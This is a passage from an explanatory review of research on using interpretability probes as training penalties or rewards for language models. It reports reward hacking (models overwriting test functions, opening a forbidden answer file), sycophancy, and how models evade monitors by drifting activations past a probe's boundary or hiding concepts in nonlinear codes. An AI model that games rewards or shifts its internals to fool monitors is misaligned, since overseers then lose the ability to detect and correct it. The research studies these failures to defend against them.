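The drop from 17.5 to 7.4 is the 58% reduction that Prasad and colleagues report for the trained model and its probes together. The trained model alone made only 10% fewer false claims. Inserting the follow-ups contributed the most, 35 points, after which the model wrote the rest of its answer more carefully. Some of the reduction needs no training, since the original Gemma achieved 31% with the same probes and inserted follow-ups. The trained model reached about 57% with one follow-up per claim, so training accounted for a little under half of the total.

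The reward also taught Gemma to stop maintaining claims, because maintaining one always earned 0. Before training, it maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. Afterwards it maintained almost none. It wrongly corrected or retracted about 0.9 true claims per answer while repairing about 3.1 false ones. The total of 7.4 accounts for these wrong changes, but the trade-off would be worse for a user with fewer false claims to begin with.

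Training Gemma to imitate the labelled follow-ups, without reinforcement learning, gave a reduction of 39% in the one run that Prasad and colleagues evaluated. They also had Gemma grade its own follow-ups in writing. The probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than these grades at choosing among 256 follow-ups. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on the written grades hallucinated more than before. So Gemma's activations contained information about its mistakes that it couldn't state when asked. Goodfire's shorter account, *Features as Rewards*, suggests possible reasons. For instance, the model may be unsure whether a task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded confident answers.

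Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The saving is smaller for a single project, because someone must first pay for the millions of labels used to train the probes.

The side effects were mostly small. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by about a point or less, except for a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on the knowledge test MMLU. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken follow-up derailed the text; for example, the model denied knowing the court case it was discussing. Gemini graded the final test with the same prompts that produced the training labels, so its systematic mistakes would not show up in the results. Prasad and colleagues did check samples by hand.

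The probes still worked after training. They detected 61% of the trained model's false claims from its own activations, compared with 62% for the original model. When the probes were used to choose among follow-ups, the chosen follow-ups repaired 55% of the detected false claims, whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy, but they report no run with reward probes on the changing model, so their results don't show how much it mattered.

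### A direction for taking shortcuts

A probe can also help when the reward has a loophole. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied reward hacking, where a model earns the proxy reward without doing the task. Their models worked on programming problems and got 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing all the tests. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without being told to, they learned within about 25 steps to replace the tests with code that always passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions per step could count towards training, the models started hacking sooner.

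To detect this, they used a difference of means that needed no examples of hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences on everyday subjects that differed only in attitude. One sentence might describe closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and its partner would describe fixing the problem. The concept direction is the average difference between their activations over 60 pairs:

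d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The shortcut direction ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly. On the programming task, it separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57, so the shortcut direction wasn't just detecting style.

During training, the program scores each response by h·d and calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average for the same prompt. Wu and Tang write that h comes from the last token of the prompt, but all responses to a prompt would then get the same score, so they presumably mean the response. If z is positive, the program lowers the reward r in one of two ways:

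additive: r − αz  multiplicative: r·(1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)))

The table gives percentages for two small models. Wu and Tang measured the hack rate when the models could overwrite the tests, and the share of problems solved when the tests were locked.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
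| Direction removed while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from another language model as judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Additive penalty, α = 2 | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative penalty, α = 2 | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Tests locked during training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative penalty's advantage to its focus on high-reward responses. A simpler explanation may be that it can push the reward for a hack below the reward for an honest failure. A hack normally scores 3.5, and an honest attempt that compiles but fails scores 0.5. For a hack with z = 1, the additive penalty lowers the score to 1.5, which is still higher than the honest failure's. The multiplicative penalty lowers it to 0.94 at α = 1, where the hack rate was 84%, and to −1.6 at α = 2, where the hack rate was 24.9%.

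At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty removes the entire reward from every response with an above-average score, including correct solutions. Yet with the tests locked during training, Phi-4-mini solved almost as many problems with the penalty (15.0%) as without it (15.2%), perhaps because honest solutions lost their reward more or less at random.

Wu and Tang also checked that training hadn't moved the concept direction. The direction in the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical. But they checked only models trained without the penalty, whose training didn't reward moving it.

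### Comparing ways to use a monitor

Wong and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with ten training runs per setting. Their programming task had the same rewards and loophole. The monitor was either a probe or a larger language model acting as a judge. The probe was trained on examples of deception and sycophancy unrelated to programming. It read the activations of the model being trained, and any response that scored above its threshold lost 3 points of reward. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

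Part of the explanation is that the probe missed so many hacks that hacking had a higher average reward than honest attempts, even before the model learned to evade the probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.84, but at its threshold it caught only 51% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest responses. The average reward for a hack was therefore 3.5 − 3 × 0.51, or about 2. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began, so their average reward was 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.10, or about 1.25.

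Wong and colleagues measured how the model evaded the probe by scoring the same response with the trained model's activations and with the original model's. The difference, which they call representation drift, isolates changes in the activations from changes in the text. In every run with this probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe already tended to miss. The activations then drifted too, lowering the probe's score by 0.24 on average. Detaching the score, which removes the second term of the gradient, did not prevent this drift. The drift was strongest at and just below the layer that the probe read, and probes on later layers showed no such fall in score.

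Judges also lost accuracy as the model adapted to them. The four that Wong and colleagues compared were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones stayed more accurate during it. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate and made mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn.

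Wong and colleagues also varied the probe's influence on the reward. Small penalties didn't stop the hacking, while larger ones suppressed it better but caused more drift. When the penalty grew in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that the probe didn't flag, some of them a single irrelevant line of code. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them prevented the drift, but the model still learned hacks that the probe missed. Even dropping every true hack didn't prevent hacking in four of ten runs, because the model kept learning from responses that overwrote the tests but didn't count as hacks, such as those that also solved the problem.

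A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs did much better. It had an AUROC of 0.98 and prevented hacking both when Wong and colleagues repeated those runs and when they did new runs with the problems in a different order. The activations drifted only in the new runs, by 0.32. The designer can train such a probe only after letting the model hack and labelling the results.

Making the problems easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking on the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, six runs did. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that hacking takes over when honest attempts rarely earn reward.

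The two studies got different results on how well a probe works as a penalty. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B, and their multiplicative penalty cut its hack rate from 79% to 18%. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps rather than 200, which left more time for evasion. Wu and Tang's penalty also compares responses to the same prompt, so it always penalises the most suspicious ones, whereas a fixed threshold stops working once all the scores have drifted below it. These explanations are guesses, because neither group tested the other's method.

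Wong and colleagues applied their lessons to two other tasks, with lower thresholds, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe that only dropped responses. In a medical chat, where the reward gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both monitors cut such agreement by more than 20 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The other task was to write short biographies, with double marks for the number of facts. Without a monitor, the model learned to invent facts, and the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%. The stronger judge stopped this, but the probe reduced it by only 9 points, even though Prasad and colleagues had used probes successfully against hallucinations. The labels probably explain the difference. Prasad and colleagues labelled claims from their own model on the same kind of question,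 whereas the biography probe's labels came from a general collection of hallucinations, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.68 on this task.

In one run on the programming task, the probe had a low threshold and flagged about 60% of responses at first, and the model never learned to hack. But when Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on hacks from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before this training.

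## What continued training does to a penalised concept

That run was a success judged by the model's behaviour, because the model never learned to hack, but a failure judged by the probe. A third measure is the accuracy of a new probe fitted to the trained model. If the original probe fails and the new one works, the concept is still in the activations in a changed form. If both fail, the model may have stopped representing the concept, or may represent it in a way that neither probe can read.

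### Toxic replies from a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, took all three measurements on Gemma-3-1B, a billion-parameter model with no safety training. The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier classified each reply as toxic or non-toxic. Wehner and Fritz fitted each linear probe to layer 20 activations from 500 labelled replies.

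The first method used a probe to choose training examples. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe picked the least and most toxic reply to each. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the less toxic reply more likely relative to the more toxic one, while limiting how far the model moved from its starting point. For comparison, the text classifier picked the pairs in a separate version. The held-out probes in the table were fitted before training and were not used in it.

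| What picked the pairs | Toxic replies (%) | AUROC, original probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23 | – | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11 | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training gives the model an incentive to keep the information the probe uses, because the model has to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. But whichever detector picked the pairs, the model received only the texts, and the probe had scored them before training began. A simpler explanation for why the probe still works is that no update rewarded the model for changing the probe's score on a given text. This doesn't explain the low AUROC after training on the classifier's pairs, which may be noise, since they ran each method only once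 and the trained model wrote few toxic replies on which to test the probes.

The second method trained the model to imitate the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might with unfiltered text from the internet, and added a direct penalty:

L = L_text + λp

L_text is the log loss on the next token, p is the probe's estimate that the text is toxic, and λ was 1. On 100 test prompts, toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies. The original probes' AUROC was 0.97 without the penalty and 0.94 to 0.96 with it. Refitted probes scored 0.96 to 0.97.

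In preference training, the probe affected only which texts became more likely. The second method kept the text fixed, so training could reduce the penalty only by changing the activations behind it. As expected, this did little to improve the model's replies.

### When the model satisfies a frozen probe

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, let the model write its own text and trained it against probes alone, with no examples of good behaviour. For harmlessness they used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. The loss is

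L = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

where the average runs over the tokens of the model's answers. The score z = w·h + b is positive when the probe reads the activation h as harmful, so a token stops adding to the loss once it scores −1 or lower. The KL term grows as the model's predictions on ordinary instructions move away from the original model's. The training program passes the gradient through z to the model's weights.

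At each of 50 steps, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe reads layer 19. Libon and colleagues then either leave the probe unchanged, keep fitting it to the model's current activations, or fit a new one from scratch. The labels always come from the same 1,500 answers written in advance. They also try a detector made of 16 nonlinear probes, any of which can flag a token.

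The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 new requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AUROC of a linear probe refitted after training.

| Detector | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Refitted AUROC, Mistral | Refitted AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
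| Linear probe, new at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, new at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Small differences between these scores mean little, because the Llama model trained against the continuously updated linear probe scored 0.22 in one test and 0.35 in another on the same 40 requests. But the gap between frozen probes and the others is large and appears with both models.

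With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the model kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction, away from the side the probe classifies as harmful. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. A typical harmful token then adds nothing to the probe loss, although the two averages are still 4 apart. Updating the probe moves its boundary back between the two groups, so the shift no longer lets harmful text avoid the penalty.

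The AUROC can't reveal such a shift because it depends only on how a detector ranks cases. If every score falls by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, even though a monitor with a fixed threshold would stop raising alarms.

The less harmful models seldom refused a request outright, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the chosen models. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The loss lowers the probe's score without specifying a good answer, so part of the drop in harm comes from useless answers.

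The results for honesty were cleaner. The model was Qwen3-14B, and the probes read 16 of its layers. The test checks whether the model, under pressure from a prompt, contradicts what it says when asked plainly. On 100 such prompts, continuously updated detectors raised the share of honest answers from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with 16 linear probes, and the text stayed coherent.

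Refitted probes still recognised lies that the model had been instructed to tell, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. A probe fitted to those lies was never good at detecting the kind that the honesty test measures, scoring 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

### Movement, erasure and nonlinear encoding

Fel and colleagues used images to study what happens to a concept inside the network because images let them control the concept exactly. They pasted 2,066 birds onto backgrounds so that every land bird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. Either the bird or the background was therefore enough to predict the label. They then tested the network on new birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

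Ordinary training of DINOv2, a vision network, gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Training with penalties that make the network's decision rely less on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The penalties act along the direction given by the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds. Fel and colleagues computed this direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and recomputed it every 100 training steps.

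The penalised direction has to be recomputed because the concept can move to another one. Suppose the decision is s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, with the background in z₁ and the bird's shape in z₂. A penalty on the first direction drives w₁ to zero. But the background still predicts every training label, so the earlier layers can lower the task loss by adding background information to z₂, which the decision already uses. The decision then depends on the background again, while the penalty stays at zero. When Fel and colleagues left the penalty on the original direction, worst-group accuracy improved, but the background moved to a new direction where the penalty had no effect.

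When the model's representation of the background moves, recomputing the direction locates it again and moves the penalty to it. The direction has to be recomputed before the concept grows back. Fel and colleagues proved that in a simple linear model, regrowth starts at once, at a rate proportional to the correlation between the concept and the model's remaining errors. Regrowth slows as the model learns to solve the task without the concept. In the bird experiment, recomputing the direction every 50 steps was fast enough to keep up with regrowth, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

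The network can also erase the concept from a layer. One of the penalties multiplies the slope of the decision along the background direction by the amount of background in the activation. It falls to zero if the decision ignores the background, but also if the earlier layers stop passing the background on. When Fel and colleagues applied this penalty to the last layer, the earlier layers stopped passing the background on, and neither the original probe nor a refitted nonlinear one could identify it. A penalty on the slope alone left the original probe almost perfect. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a monitor keeps working, even when the formulas are meant to produce the same behaviour.

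Finally, the concept can persist in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose the concept c and an unrelated feature x are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network stores x and the product q = cx. Both x and q average zero whether c is 1 or −1, so no weighted sum of them separates the two cases. A nonlinear probe can recover the concept by multiplying q and x, because qx = cx² = c.

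Fel and colleagues found a similar effect with LEACE, an existing method that removes a concept from a layer by making the average activations equal with and without it. When they applied LEACE to a middle layer of the bird network throughout training, the AUROC at that layer was 0.44 for the original probe, 0.59 for a refitted linear probe and above 0.98 for a nonlinear probe. Linear probes worked again two layers later, so the network had turned the hidden background back into a form it could easily use. Their own penalties on the same layer kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.98 or higher.

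Refreshing the concept's direction during training may not keep the concept out of the network. One experiment, a single run of a small artificial network, removed the direction completely and recomputed it every K steps. With K at 20 or more, the concept kept returning in linear form, along directions that also held useful features. Each removal damaged those features too, and accuracy fell to about 50%, although 65% was possible without the concept. With K at 10 or less, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the concept almost perfectly, and accuracy stayed at 80%, nearly the best possible with the concept. Refreshing very often can therefore favour a code that linear probes miss.

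If the earlier layers are frozen, the network's representation of the concept can't change. Fel and colleagues trained only the final step of a network to recognise a collapsed lung on chest x-rays. Every patient in the training data with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. Without using drain labels, they had a language model pick out the network's visual features that seemed unrelated to the disease. Penalising reliance on these features raised accuracy on the worst-performing test group from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the level reached with balanced training data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

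### Five levels of monitoring

Because a concept can change in these ways, whether it is "still monitorable" depends on the detector. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each allowing more of the original monitor to change than the last.

| Level | Detector | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | A concept that has stayed where it was |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
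| 3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | A concept in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A probe on another layer of the same model | A concept that the first layer lacks or hides |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Anything visible in the text or image |

Success at the fifth level doesn't show that the trained model itself represents the concept. At the second, third and fourth levels, someone must fit a new probe, which requires labelled examples. A developer who keeps using the old probe gets only the first level of protection.

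### Sycophancy and a forbidden file

In language models of realistic size, Fel and colleagues found mostly movement. One experiment measured sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by how often it abandoned its answer to a factual question when the user objected. DPO made this more common, although a language model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training pairs. The preferred answers came from a large model that is far more sycophantic than the small model behind the rejected ones, and OLMo apparently learned the difference from the data as a whole. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely reduced the effect.

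A penalty on reliance kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO, while the model retained nearly all the abilities it had gained. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe stayed perfect. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a probe's score brought that share close to zero, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. These results held for all three ways of computing the penalty, each averaged over three runs. The table gives the share of old attempts that the probes classified correctly after 150 updates, weighting both classes equally.

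| How the penalty used the probe | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient passes through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Score on the model in training, used only as a reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Score on a separate frozen model, used only as a reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

The original probe's accuracy started at 0.98. All three penalties produced equally good behaviour, so a developer who watched only behaviour would not have noticed that one of them had reduced the probe's accuracy to little better than chance. The other two reduced it to 0.90 or lower.

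The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the models had never trained on, where another forbidden file held the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of games and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the arithmetic puzzles, it opened the file in 99% of games. After training with the penalties, it opened the file in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly.

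Wong and colleagues had much less success when they penalised reward hacking in programming, where most of their runs with a probe still ended in hacking. The arithmetic task may have been an easy case. The prompt gave a range for the target number, and the target was always the lowest number in that range, so once the model noticed this, it could earn full reward without the file. By contrast, Wong and colleagues' model often failed when it worked honestly.

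### A frozen probe and a frozen reader

Fel and colleagues also repeated the harmlessness experiment with Mistral and the altered Llama. Their best results came from a fixed direction applied to a frozen copy of the original model. This seems to contradict Libon and colleagues' finding that frozen probes fail.

Libon and colleagues froze the probe's weights, but the probe read activations from the model being trained, so training could change the activations without changing the text. Fel and colleagues also froze the model that supplies the activations, which they call the reader, and Prasad and colleagues did the same in their work on false claims. With a frozen reader, a given answer keeps the same score throughout training.

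The table compares the methods on the same 40 held-out requests. It also shows the share of safe but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered, and the AUROC of the original probe.

| Method | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Safe questions answered, Mistral | Safe questions answered, Llama | Original probe, Mistral | Original probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
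| Libon and colleagues' updated probe | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward from the model in training, direction updated | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Reward from the frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

An updated direction on the changing model did about as well as the frozen reader, so freezing can't explain most of the improvement. With both rewards, the training program treats the score as a fixed number, whereas the loss that Libon and colleagues used passes a gradient through the score, which directly rewards changes to the activations. A further test supports this difference as the explanation. When Fel and colleagues added such a loss to a method that had spared the original probe, the probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. When they used the same probe's score as a reward, its AUROC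 stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

The papers are therefore compatible. A developer has to keep updating the probe if the gradient passes through it, because the model will otherwise shift its activations past the probe's decision boundary. A frozen probe also works if its score serves only as a reward. Both papers found that a newly fitted linear probe could still detect harmfulness, and "without losing monitorability" in Libon and colleagues' title refers to such refitted probes. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when the gradient passed through a probe, whether or not the training program kept updating the probe it passed through.

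The comparison of behaviour is less conclusive. Fel and colleagues ran each setting once, and their rewards also differ from the probe loss in the methods used to choose the direction and assign credit to tokens. The models trained on the rewards answered fewer safe questions, so part of the reduction in harm came from greater caution in general.

Longer training widened the gap between the original and the refitted probes. After 400 updates through a probe on Mistral, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than chance and means it usually ranked harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. The concept had moved, but there was little sign that it was now encoded nonlinearly, because nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as they did for a model trained without any penalty on harm.

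Even with the frozen reader, the model's behaviour eventually degraded. With extended training, its answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness. Because the reader couldn't change, training optimised the text instead. This resembles what Goodhart's law predicts for any imperfect reward.

The angle between the old and new concept directions does not reliably show whether the original probe still works, because many directions can separate the two classes. On Mistral, the direction turned by up to 62 degrees when the gradient passed through the probe, and the original probe failed. With the frozen reader, the direction turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84.

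### Should developers train on interpretability tools?

Many safety researchers object to this family of methods. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best-known version of the objection in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on the technique people use to examine that method. His reason is that training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it, and people rely on that technique to detect misbehaviour. He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning made them hide their intent.

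Mowshowitz extends the rule to indirect pressure. If developers use a monitor to find loopholes and then close them, the loopholes that remain are the ones the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues' results support this. They only dropped flagged responses from training, and their model still learned hacks that the probe missed.

The experiments in this section support part of his argument. A gradient through the probe ruined the original detector in the puzzle and harmfulness experiments, even where behaviour improved. His prediction that developers will "rapidly lose" the ability to know what is going on has less support, because refitted probes kept working. But Fel and colleagues tested those probes on old attempts and answers whose labels they already knew, and Libon and colleagues did much the same. An auditor may not have such labels. If a model developed a new form of deception that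 nobody recognised, there would be no labelled examples to fit a probe to. The tests show that known examples of harm still look different inside the model, but not that a probe would catch whatever the trained model does next.

Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but defends a different design, modelled on human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a friend is suffering, so some detector in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. On his account, this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires differently and stores them separately, whereas a language model holds both in the same weights. In the brain, beliefs change to predict the world better, while reward changes only how desirable each belief or plan seems. Reward therefore doesn't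 directly push beliefs into a form that the detector can't read.

Byrnes later added a footnote describing a way around this. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. If it tries the second, reward will make it more likely to do so again. The separation stops reward from directly creating hidden plans, but not from selecting them. Similarly, reward can't change how the frozen reader represents a text, but it can still favour texts that the reader gets wrong. Byrnes presents his design as a direction for research and accepts that it may not work.

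Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), wants experiments to settle whether training should use internals. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Internals might also help with requirements that are hard to specify from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. He thinks a penalty can work even if it is possible to evade, provided the model has a good alternative to the unwanted behaviour that is easier than evading the penalty. The puzzle experiment offers such an alternative, because the puzzle has an easy honest solution.

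Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep refitting than about frozen ones. Developers can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, whereas repeated refitting pushes the model to become unreadable to probes in general. Libon and colleagues found little sign of this after 50 steps, although some later layers became harder to read when they fitted a new probe at every step. The hidden code in Fel and colleagues' artificial network is closer to what Nanda fears. It existed in a weak form before any refitting, and it grew to replace the linear form when they recomputed the direction every ten steps or more often. But they also removed the concept completely each time, which is harsher than penalising it.

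A commenter on Nanda's post replied that the issue is whether any detector remains that wasn't used in training. The commenter argued that if bad behaviour disappears after training on internals, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become misleading, and expects AI companies to use a method that works until somebody proves that it causes this. Nanda answered that many detectors could be built from internals, and that if linear probes break, nonlinear probes or other tools may still work. He also admitted that he doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector, so it is unclear how much developers would lose if training broke one.
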